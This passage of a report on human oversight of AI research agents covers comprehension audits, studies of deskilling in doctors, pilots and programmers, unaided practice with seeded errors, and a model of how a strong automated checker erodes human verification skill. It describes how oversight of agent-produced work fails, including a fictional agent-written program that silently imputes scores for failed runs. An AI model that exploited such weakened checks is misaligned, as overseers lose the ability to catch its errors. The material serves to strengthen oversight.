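| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but it needn't always be the same person. This suits large projects that nobody knows in full. However, one researcher may know that the agents tried twelve filters while another knows why that matters, and neither may connect the two. A team can also pass the test when the person who signs off its findings understands very little. For sign-off to mean anything, the signer should have to give the overall account, and colleagues can fill in the details.

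The audit ends in one of three grades. A pass means the contributors showed acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by someone's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. A team that builds on a departed colleague's work gets a limited period to learn it, about two months for important systems. Contributors fail if they show a single critical gap, or a pattern of smaller gaps in something important.

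After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases. The pause ends when the auditors verify that someone has acquired the missing understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. An executive is responsible for fixing the problem.

The contributors or their managers can appeal to an audit review board. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal, and the board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team doesn't get a second chance to study.

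### A fictional audit

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, drafted by an AI model and edited by them. In one, a team of five has built a program that tries many settings for adjusting a model, scores the results, and passes the best version to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the program's code. The tests pass, and people have reviewed every change. The auditors choose the program because the team's output has tripled while review comments per line have fallen.

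The team lead describes the program fluently and gives good reasons for combining several measures into one score. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A broken run could therefore outrank a working one on tests it never finished, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

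The team passes on design but fails on the code, so it fails the audit. It has to find out whether a broken run ever reached other teams, correct the program, and show that it now understands the code. The lead's first answers would have passed a fixed list of questions, and only the follow-up question exposed the gap in understanding. The case is invented, so it shows how the grading works but isn't evidence that real auditors would ask that question.

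In the other case, an engineer sees a benchmark score change by six points, runs the test again with a new seed, and reports only the second result. She can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes because it knew what it had done and could understand the criticism. Bodkin and colleagues treat errors of scientific judgment separately, partly so that teams have no reason to hide them.

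That makes sense for an audit of understanding, but it leaves a large gap in the checks on research findings. Leaving out a run because its result is awkward is the same kind of mistake as reporting only the best of twelve filters. A team could pass its audit and still sign off a false finding, so a laboratory would also need the sign-off criteria and reproductions.

### What an audit costs

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits at one laboratory. If a tenth of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as for sampled reproductions. Two auditors working full-time would complete two audits a week and finish in about three months. The pilot would take an estimated 1,000 auditor hours and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. These estimates exclude the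 auditors' onboarding and access to internal systems.

The estimate leaves out the time researchers would spend learning their own work well enough to pass. This learning could be the largest burden, though it is also the main benefit.

Bodkin and colleagues describe the pilot as future work, and there seems to be no public report that one has begun. A failed audit in the pilot would not halt anything. The pilot's main aims are to measure how long audits take and whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the problems. Including some people who had taken over a thread only the week before would help, because a working audit should give them lower grades.

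An audit by outside auditors would take about a sixth of the example team's 40 weekly checking hours. If the team had to supply the auditors too, one audit would take more than all 40 hours. The team would have time for a lighter version, in which a colleague reads the record for 40 minutes and then questions the signer for 20. That takes 80 minutes of human time, counting both people, so three a week would take four hours.

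### Review comments as a warning sign

Bodkin and colleagues suggest watching for signs that people are paying less attention, to help auditors choose what to examine. They tested one such sign on public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, measuring how often people reviewed proposed changes and how much they commented. The table compares January–March 2024, before coding agents were common, with June 2026. The last column is calculated from their published totals.

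| Who submitted the changes | Share reviewed by a person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% → 79% | 4.0 → 1.8 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | no data → 71% | no data → 1.4 | no data → 1.1 |
| Accounts with at least 300 merged changes in a quarter | 49% → 20% | 1.8 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.6 |

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half for ordinary accounts, mostly because the changes under review got larger. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Changes with and without detected AI use received equally many comments. Bodkin and colleagues read the decline per line as a sign of reduced attention, which it may well be. Reviewers who write the same number of comments on twice as much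 code may be reading less carefully, or the extra lines may need little comment. The study also counted lines in automatically generated files, which people have no reason to read.

Much of the fall in review for the busiest accounts reflects a change in which projects the study covered. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. The gap between changes made with and without AI also disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

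Even a real fall in comments wouldn't prove that people understood less. A reviewer can fully understand a change and have nothing to add. People may discuss their work elsewhere, and an AI reviewer may have already dealt with the small mistakes. Many comments can also indicate problems. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than changes from people, and suggests that complex tasks need more discussion.

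Reviewers' comments also reveal little about the person who submitted the work, and an audit tests that person's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues accept that these figures can only suggest where to look, and that good figures don't show good understanding. Their pilot could test whether teams with fewer comments do worse in audits.

### Objections to comprehension audits

A researcher who hears on Monday about an audit on Wednesday might cram, and can learn a lot in two days, especially with an AI model as a tutor. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and records from the time of the decision. These should expose someone who has memorised a summary, but they would work less well against someone who has learned the material since Monday, because the auditors depend partly on that person's honesty about when they learned it.

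The audits should, however, encourage people to study the work before they sign off. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An audit makes people formally accountable, but it may not make them feel accountable, particularly if they are unlikely to be chosen.

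Three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues cite, are more encouraging. People who handed part of a task to an aid did worse on a later memory test they weren't expecting. The loss almost vanished when they had to use the aid but knew the test was coming. If this carries over to research, even occasional audits could change how people read their agents' work.

Audits could also produce scapegoats. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert while keeping track of the agent's plan, sources and past actions. Guidance on oversight rarely addresses whether anyone can do this. A laboratory could give a researcher twenty findings a week to approve and then blame her when she can't explain one. Bodkin and colleagues reply that teams answer collectively, the organisation bears the consequences, and audit results must not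 affect anyone's performance review.

Those rules would help, but colleagues could still notice whose answers delayed a release. In a team of two, holding the team responsible is also nearly the same as holding each person responsible. Audit reports should therefore include how many findings each person had to approve and how much time they had, so that the manager who set an impossible workload is held responsible for it.

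The auditors' independence is harder to secure. A laboratory that pays its auditors, or can withdraw their access, gives them a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers. Bodkin and colleagues think the second level would give auditors enough access and time to test comprehension. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised embedded outside evaluators, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

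Auditors who have access still have a conflict of interest. Bodkin and colleagues want a review board to oversee the auditors, and ideally a law requiring audits in which the laboratory doesn't choose the auditor. They concede that auditing organisations now depend mostly on voluntary cooperation from a handful of laboratories, which may make them reluctant to report failures. Colleagues who examine each other have a milder conflict, because each examiner may soon be examined in turn.

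A more basic objection is that nobody fully understands neural networks. Nuclear operators also have to pass examinations, but the principles of their machines are well understood. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the limited tier of their scheme requires contributors to know only as much about a model's inner workings as the industry generally does. This is a good answer for most of what a signer has to know, because the number of filters tried, the choice of benchmark and the treatment of blank answers are ordinary facts about an experiment. But if researchers everywhere delegate more of their work, the industry's general knowledge may decline, and the standard would decline with it. Auditors could avoid this by writing down what contributors must know and recording a reason for every later reduction.

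### How much understanding is enough

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. This is the least understanding a person in a given role must keep, when working with AI assistance, for their oversight to remain meaningful. It doesn't require the ability to do all the work by hand.

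The threshold consists of three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for a lack of another. Verification means finding unsupported steps and contradictions in the AI's output, such as a gain that comes from the best of twelve attempts. Reconstruction means rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure and without an AI summary, for instance by tracing the two-point gain from the training data to the final score. Boundary awareness means recognising when to stop or call for help, for example when another team wants to use the filter on a model far larger than any in the tests.

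Lin and colleagues recommend testing these abilities without AI help. For software, they suggest having people diagnose planted bugs or trace the causes of a past incident. The planted-bug method also applies to research. They warn that routine checks turn into box-ticking when an organisation rewards speed. To counter this, they suggest making questions specific to the work, asking them mainly when something is new, uncertain or important, and counting time spent on understanding as good performance.

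They further claim that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold, but their position paper doesn't measure such a point. Oversight can also decline steeply without a threshold. Suppose that diagnosing a fault takes three steps, and that a person has the same chance of completing each. If that chance is 90%, the person diagnoses 73% of faults (0.9³). At 70%, they diagnose 34%, and at 50%, about 13%. A moderate loss of understanding causes a large loss of ability, but oversight doesn't suddenly fail at any particular level. The decline would also differ for each kind of fault, since a person may be good at spotting leaked test questions and bad at statistics.

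Lin and colleagues answer the criticism that the concept is abstract by saying this is deliberate, so that each field has to specify what its overseers must know. This explains why they give no universal number, but not how a laboratory can find its own. The grades in a comprehension audit depend on the auditors' judgment, and Sankaranarayanan chose the pass mark of 3 before the trial.

A team could set a better pass mark by comparing people's scores on comprehension checks with how many known faults they later catch. The mark could be, say, the score above which people catch 80% of the faults. Finding that score would take many more observations than ten researchers can supply in a few months. The team would also have to decide how much risk to accept, and should require a higher percentage for a finding that will determine a large training run than for one that only suggests another small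 experiment.

When people can't reach the required level of understanding, Lin and colleagues recommend either changing how they work with the AI, by adding a second reviewer or limiting the AI's autonomy, or giving the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. If the owner of the filter thread couldn't explain why a winner's gain tends to shrink, the finding would need sign-off from a colleague who could, or the agents would have to wait until the owner had learned it.

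## Evidence that unused research skills decay

An owner who can't explain why a lucky winner's gain tends to shrink may have forgotten the reason, may never have learned it, or may know it but not have thought of it because the agents usually do the thinking. Their approval is equally poor in each case, but the remedies differ. People who have lost a skill need practice, people who never learned it need teaching, and people who have stopped trying may only need a reason to try.

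Each problem also takes a different kind of study to detect. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without AI before and after a period of using it, and rule out other causes of the decline. To show that a skill never formed, they can have some people learn with AI and others without it, then test everyone unaided. If people lose access to AI and minutes later do worse at something they learned years ago, forgetting can't be the cause. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, pilots and programmers, so its relevance to research depends on how similar their skills are to those of researchers.

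### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the system was on some days and off others, at random. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

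Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they already had the skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

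The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes may explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and listed time trends, changes in the mix of patients, and the season as other possible explanations. In reply to published letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the work as hypothesis-generating.

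Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the marker. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. If that habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would find fewer adenomas even though they still knew how to find them. Budzyń and colleagues' design can't distinguish such a habit from a loss of skill.

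Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway that bears on this question. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

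Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI.

That is plausible, but the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Doctors could also have regained any skill they had lost during the last phase, when each was supposed to perform at least 100 examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* offers reassurance from a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway,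 which could hide a loss.

A research team that uses agents every day and occasionally has to judge something without them is more like the Polish doctors. If the effect is temporary, the team could recover its ability by working without agents for a while, but it would still be at a disadvantage in an emergency.

### Pilots who rely on automation

Aviation has a longer record of research on skill decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews this research in its discussion of verification capacity, people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker they usually rely on. It cites simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly manually.

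A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues fits this pattern. According to Gan and Gan, it found that skills fade when people don't use them, and that cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Nearly all research skills are cognitive, so this is a reason to expect them to fade relatively fast. But a laboratory can't use such a broad comparison to predict whether its researchers will struggle to design an experiment after three months without practice or after three years.

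Long experience may not protect people from skill decay either. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision landing approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. If research is similar, someone who debugged an experiment last month may be better at checking a finding than the laboratory's most senior scientist.

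This comparison between pilots doesn't show that any of them got worse, and those who flew by hand more often may have differed in other ways. The evidence on pilots therefore supports skill loss without proving that automation caused it. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence from medicine or aviation isolates the effect of a change in practice on later detection, or shows how long retraining takes to restore it.

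### Programmers who never form the skill

The evidence that AI can stop people from forming a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomized experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

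The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points) and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by making mistakes and fixing them. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. This is a reason to worry that one OpenAI team has stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions.

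More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' coding experience, and those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Senior staff as well as juniors therefore risk failing to form new skills. Methods in AI research change so fast that even experts regularly have to learn new ones.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people in the AI group had used the assistant:

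| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
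| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked questions to improve their own understanding did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask. Sankaranarayanan's trial assigned people to groups at random and found that having to explain the AI's code helped, which supports a causal reading. The top row is the most relevant to agents, because a researcher can still ask questions after an agent has written all the code.

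Knowing about the quiz didn't prevent the loss. According to Anthropic, where both researchers did this work, participants knew that a quiz would follow but had been told to work as fast as possible. A warning worked much better in Grinschgl and colleagues' memory experiments. So expecting an audit may not help much if researchers are also under pressure to produce findings quickly.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested knowledge within minutes of the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Anthropic acknowledges this in its summary. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less of the user.

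Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described learning with AI as shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something and asked only about project conventions, business rules and architecture. This may be a better use of senior colleagues' time, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand. The study relied on the developers' own impressions and had no comparison group or test of skill.

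### Worse performance after fifteen minutes

Some of what looks like lost skill may be a short-lived drop in effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people recruited online solve fraction problems. They gave some of them help from GPT-5, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost GPT-5 solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

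That experiment may have exaggerated the difference, because weak participants could pass the entry criterion by copying the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone unaided at the start. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints. As in the Trio study, people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the drop.

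Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people who had AI may instead have got used to easy answers, or the others may have benefited from solving eleven more problems on their own. Either way, a team that tests its researchers right after switching off the agents could mistake a temporary drop for deskilling. It should first give them a few practice problems and see whether their performance recovers.

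Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) as initial evidence that people who write essays with language models show reduced brain connectivity. The study can't show that anyone has lost the ability to do research, because connectivity isn't a measure of skill and essay writing is only loosely related to judging experiments. Liu and colleagues also list it among the studies with small samples.

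### How close the evidence is to research

| Research skill | Most relevant evidence | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Programmers who had relied on AI did worse on debugging questions and at repairing a fault | Near for a skill that never forms, distant for losing one |
| Noticing an implausible result | Experienced doctors found fewer adenomas without AI | Distant |
| Reading a training curve | The same colonoscopy results, since both tasks involve spotting a faint visual pattern | Distant |
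| Designing a control | The general finding that unused cognitive skills fade | Direct evidence absent |
| Choosing problems | The same general finding | Direct evidence absent |

Debugging code in an unfamiliar library is close to what researchers do when an experiment fails. However, mistakes in Trio code usually produce an error message, while a scoring script that counts blank answers as correct runs without one.

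Spotting an adenoma is like noticing an implausible result because in both cases nobody says there is something to find. But a doctor knows what an adenoma looks like, whereas a researcher has to know how large gains usually are to find a two-point gain suspicious. Researchers learn this by seeing many results, including dull ones, and most of those now go to agents first.

Designing a control means working out what else could explain a result and arranging an experiment to rule it out. Tests of this skill are hard to score because several designs may be good. The ability to choose research problems is even harder to test because a choice may take years to prove right or wrong. People still choose most problems themselves, so they keep getting practice. But they might choose worse problems if they no longer know from experience which experiments tend to fail, though this is conjecture.

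The colonoscopy studies followed working professionals for months or years, while the experiments with programmers lasted an hour or two. Neither involved researchers supervising agents. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Usage records cover that scale, but show only what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. To settle whether unused research skills decay, someone would have to follow the same researchers for a year or more, record which tasks they still did themselves, and regularly test them without AI.

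### Skills that may safely lapse

Hardly any scientists still do long calculations by hand, and few people regret it. Some other research skills may also fall out of use with little regret. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect details such as remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument about doctors in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think the Polish doctors may have reallocated their skill. If AI reliably points out growths, a doctor can give less attention to watching every frame and more to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. On this view, the change is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable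 or misleading.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the AI is always on, patients could still benefit overall, even though their doctors have become worse at finding adenomas without it. But in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors note that doctors in those trials may already have lost some unaided skill, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also warned that an unsupervised AI system could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. A research group has the same problem if its agents all use the same faulty scoring script.

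People also gain skills from working with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mostly building for and directing agents. Some were learning to write down, for agents to follow, standards they had applied by instinct. But the question asked about gains, so the answers provide little evidence about losses. Developers may also overestimate what they have learned.

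The new skills are valuable, but they don't necessarily replace the old ones. A researcher may become excellent at dividing work among agents and noticing when one is stuck, but still miss that the benchmark can't answer the research question. Calculators are a favourable precedent because they almost never make arithmetic mistakes, and a rough estimate is enough to reveal a mistyped number. Agents make more varied mistakes, and their conclusions are often harder to check.

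People can therefore let a skill lapse if something else reliably catches the errors it helped them catch. In the filter thread, nobody needs to remember how to write a scoring script from scratch, but someone needs to think to ask what the script does with blank answers. It's unclear whether people who have never written such a script, or haven't for years, would think to ask, and this is probably the strongest reason for caution about letting the hands-on skill go.

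### How to tell whether a lost skill still matters

Losing a research skill matters if it causes people to miss faults that the rest of the workflow also misses. A drop in scores on tests taken without AI isn't enough to show this, because researchers normally have AI to help them.

A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning some researchers to keep doing a task by hand, such as writing their own evaluation code, while others delegate it entirely. After several months, both groups would review findings with their usual AI tools. Some findings would be verified work with errors deliberately added, of the kind that the skill should help people notice. If the group that kept practising catches more of these errors, the skill still matters. If both groups catch equally many, it may be safe to let the skill lapse for ordinary work.

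The laboratory should then repeat the comparison without AI, because a skill that makes no difference on a normal day may matter a great deal when people have to make decisions and can't use or trust their agents. OpenAI's staff were in that position after the July compromise.

The example team of ten is too small to get a quick answer. If practice raises the share of faults people catch from 60% to 80%, the team would need about 80 reviews of faulty findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With five people in each group, everyone would have to review 16 faulty findings, plus enough sound ones that they don't expect a fault every time. Differences between individuals would increase the number of reviews needed. A large laboratory could run this experiment within a few months, and several small teams could pool their results.

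## Scheduled practice without AI

A team can start practising before it has the results of such an experiment. In unaided practice, people regularly do research tasks without AI to keep or build skill, and take tests that show which errors they can still catch. This tackles deskilling more directly than records or gates do. But most of the practice hours produce no findings, so a busy team can easily put it off.

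### How a practice programme works

The team first lists the errors its members must be able to catch, because a goal like "staying sharp" is too vague to test. For the filter thread, the list might include a report that shows only the best of many versions, test questions that leaked into the training data, a scoring script that mishandles blank answers, and a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. The team can leave out errors that software reliably catches.

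The team then decides which tools to switch off. Gan and Gan suggest asking what information reviewers would still have if their usual automated checker were unavailable. A team preparing to lose its agents would practise without agents, chat assistants or automatic code review, but keep the logs, the raw results and ordinary statistics software.

A colleague who isn't taking part picks the tasks from current work, so that people practise on the methods they now have to judge. In a short task, someone gets a finding with its code and logs and has 15 minutes to decide whether it is sound. If they think it isn't, they have to point to the fault, so that they don't get credit for a lucky guess. In longer tasks, people make something, such as a scoring script or a control experiment. Each session should begin with a few unscored problems, since people may do worse at first without AI help.

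The correct answers have to come from something other than the agents' output, such as a reproduction or two experts who independently reached the same verdict. Otherwise people learn to agree with the agents even when the agents are wrong. Soon after the test, the colleague shows each person which faults they missed and what evidence would have revealed them. Everyone takes a test with new cases every few months.

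The minimum score should be a detection rate rather than hours of practice, because people can spend ten hours on exercises and learn nothing. Anyone who scores below the minimum practises more and signs off findings only with a colleague who has met it, until they pass a retest.

There seems to be no published trial of such a programme among researchers who use agents. Gan and Gan describe their tests as proposals that nobody has validated, but they cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Well-designed exercises can therefore replace some real work, at least in medicine.

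### Live tasks, past cases and seeded errors

| Source of tasks | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Live tasks, such as writing the scoring code for a new finding by hand | Realistic, and the result is useful | Nobody knows the right answer yet, and the thread has to wait |
| Past cases, such as a finding the team later withdrew | Real faults with known answers | Few in number, people may remember them, and they include only faults that someone noticed |
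| Seeded errors, meaning known faults planted in otherwise verified work | Known answers, and as many cases as the team needs | They measure only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant |

Live tasks are best for practice, and seeded errors are best for scoring. Past cases are useful for teaching and for checking that the seeded errors resemble natural ones.

Planting an error well takes some care. For example, to check whether reviewers notice leaked test questions, the person planting the error should put some of those questions into the training data and rerun the experiment, so that the code, logs and results all agree. If they only raise the final score by hand, reviewers may notice that it doesn't match the log, which is a different skill. Different people should take turns planting errors, because reviewers can learn one colleague's habits.

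The team can seed errors in an announced test, where people know that some cases are faulty, to measure what they can find when they are looking. It can also slip an occasional error into the ordinary sign-off queue to measure what people find on a normal working day. A gap between the two results suggests automation bias or haste, and more practice may not close it. Everyone should know that the team plants errors, but not when. Software has to keep a sealed list of the planted errors and stop other teams from building on them.

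Exercises can also become too predictable. A 2013 NASA study found that pilots' trained responses to abnormal events may not carry over well to real flights, where the events come as a surprise. If every January exercise contains a leaked test set, people will learn to expect it, and the exercise may not prepare them to notice a leak they aren't expecting.

### Scoring misses and false alarms together

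A reviewer who rejects every finding catches every fault, so the test has to include sound findings as well. It then yields two proportions. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645, and z(0.05) is −1.645.

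A d′ of zero means someone flags sound and faulty findings equally often. Suppose Ana flags 50 of 100 faulty findings and 5 of 100 sound ones. Her d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Ben flags 80 of the faulty findings but also 40 of the sound ones, so his d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10. Ana is better at telling faulty findings from sound ones, and Ben catches more faults mainly because he is readier to flag any finding.

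In principle, the team can also use d′ to compare performance on a test where half the cases are faulty with performance in ordinary work, where perhaps a tenth are, because a change in how suspicious people are doesn't by itself change d′. But people who expect half the cases to be faulty probably also look harder, so the announced test may still overstate how well they detect faults in ordinary work.

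### Why a better checker can leave people worse prepared

Gan and Gan use d′ in an economic model of an organisation whose people check work together with an automated checker. In each period, the organisation decides how much routine work people keep doing by hand and how much separate training they get. Both cost money, but skill fades without them, and the checker is sometimes unavailable. The organisation looks ahead and minimises the total cost of practice, training and undetected errors. It bears the full cost of those errors, so it can't cut practice at someone else's expense.

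If the automated checker improves, it catches most of the errors people would have caught, so their skill adds less while it works. Practice still takes as much time as before, so the organisation cuts it. When the checker then fails, people are less able to catch errors themselves.

In the model, evidence from different sources adds up in units of d′ squared:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

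The baseline of 0.25 is people's detection ability without training for the task. The checker's term drops to zero when the checker fails. Gan and Gan hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the detection rate is the share of a standard bell curve below d′ − 1.645.

With the weakest of three checkers (2.25 in these units), raising human skill from 0.48 to 1.48 would raise detection by about 10 percentage points. With the strongest (16), the same increase would add only 0.2 points. Gan and Gan then simulated what each organisation would do during a long period with a working checker, followed by an interruption:

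| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People who work with the strongest checker do a little separate training but no routine practice. When the checker first fails, they detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people untrained for the task would detect.

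These are simulated outcomes from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so nobody should read 21.5% as a forecast for a research team. Several assumptions produce the result:

- The checker and people provide separate evidence, so a better checker reduces the value of human skill. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by pointing an expert to a suspicious step that only an expert can judge.
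- People lose 15% of their skill in each period without practice or training, and new training counts from the next period. A period has no fixed length. Slower decay would make the loss smaller.
- The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, mostly in long stretches. A working period has only a 3% chance of being followed by a failure, so practice seldom pays off soon.
- The costs of practice, training and errors are such that giving up all routine practice is worthwhile with the strongest checker.

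The comparison is also extreme. With the weakest checker, people do all routine work by hand, which no team that uses agents would do. The 21.5% figure is the worst case, after a long stretch without interruptions. Averaged over all simulated interruptions, detection in the first period was about 28%.

The model therefore supports conclusions about the direction of the effect but not its size. It is most useful for explaining how an organisation can lose its verification capacity without anyone being careless. Over the whole simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker missed 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest. Its people would have missed even fewer if they had kept practising, but in the model that practice would have cost more than the errors it prevented. Giving up routine practice can therefore be the right choice if the aim is to minimise the average combined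 cost of practice, training and errors.

A team may also want to guarantee a minimum detection rate during interruptions, when a missed error could do unusual harm. In the model, guaranteeing 50% detection did not raise the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, but raised them by about 15% with the strongest. With a better checker, ordinary work provides too little practice, so the team has to spend more on dedicated practice.

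In the model, an interruption starts when people know that the checker has failed. In research, a checker may fail without anyone noticing, for example because the agents have moved on to a kind of experiment it handles badly. The team can look for this by running the checker alone on each new set of test cases. A drop in its d′ would reveal the failure.

### How much skill to hold before an interruption

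A team might plan to retrain people once it loses its agents. But training takes time to work, and people go on losing skill until it does. Gan and Gan give a formula for how much skill the team needs at the start:

starting skill = required skill / q^(L−1)

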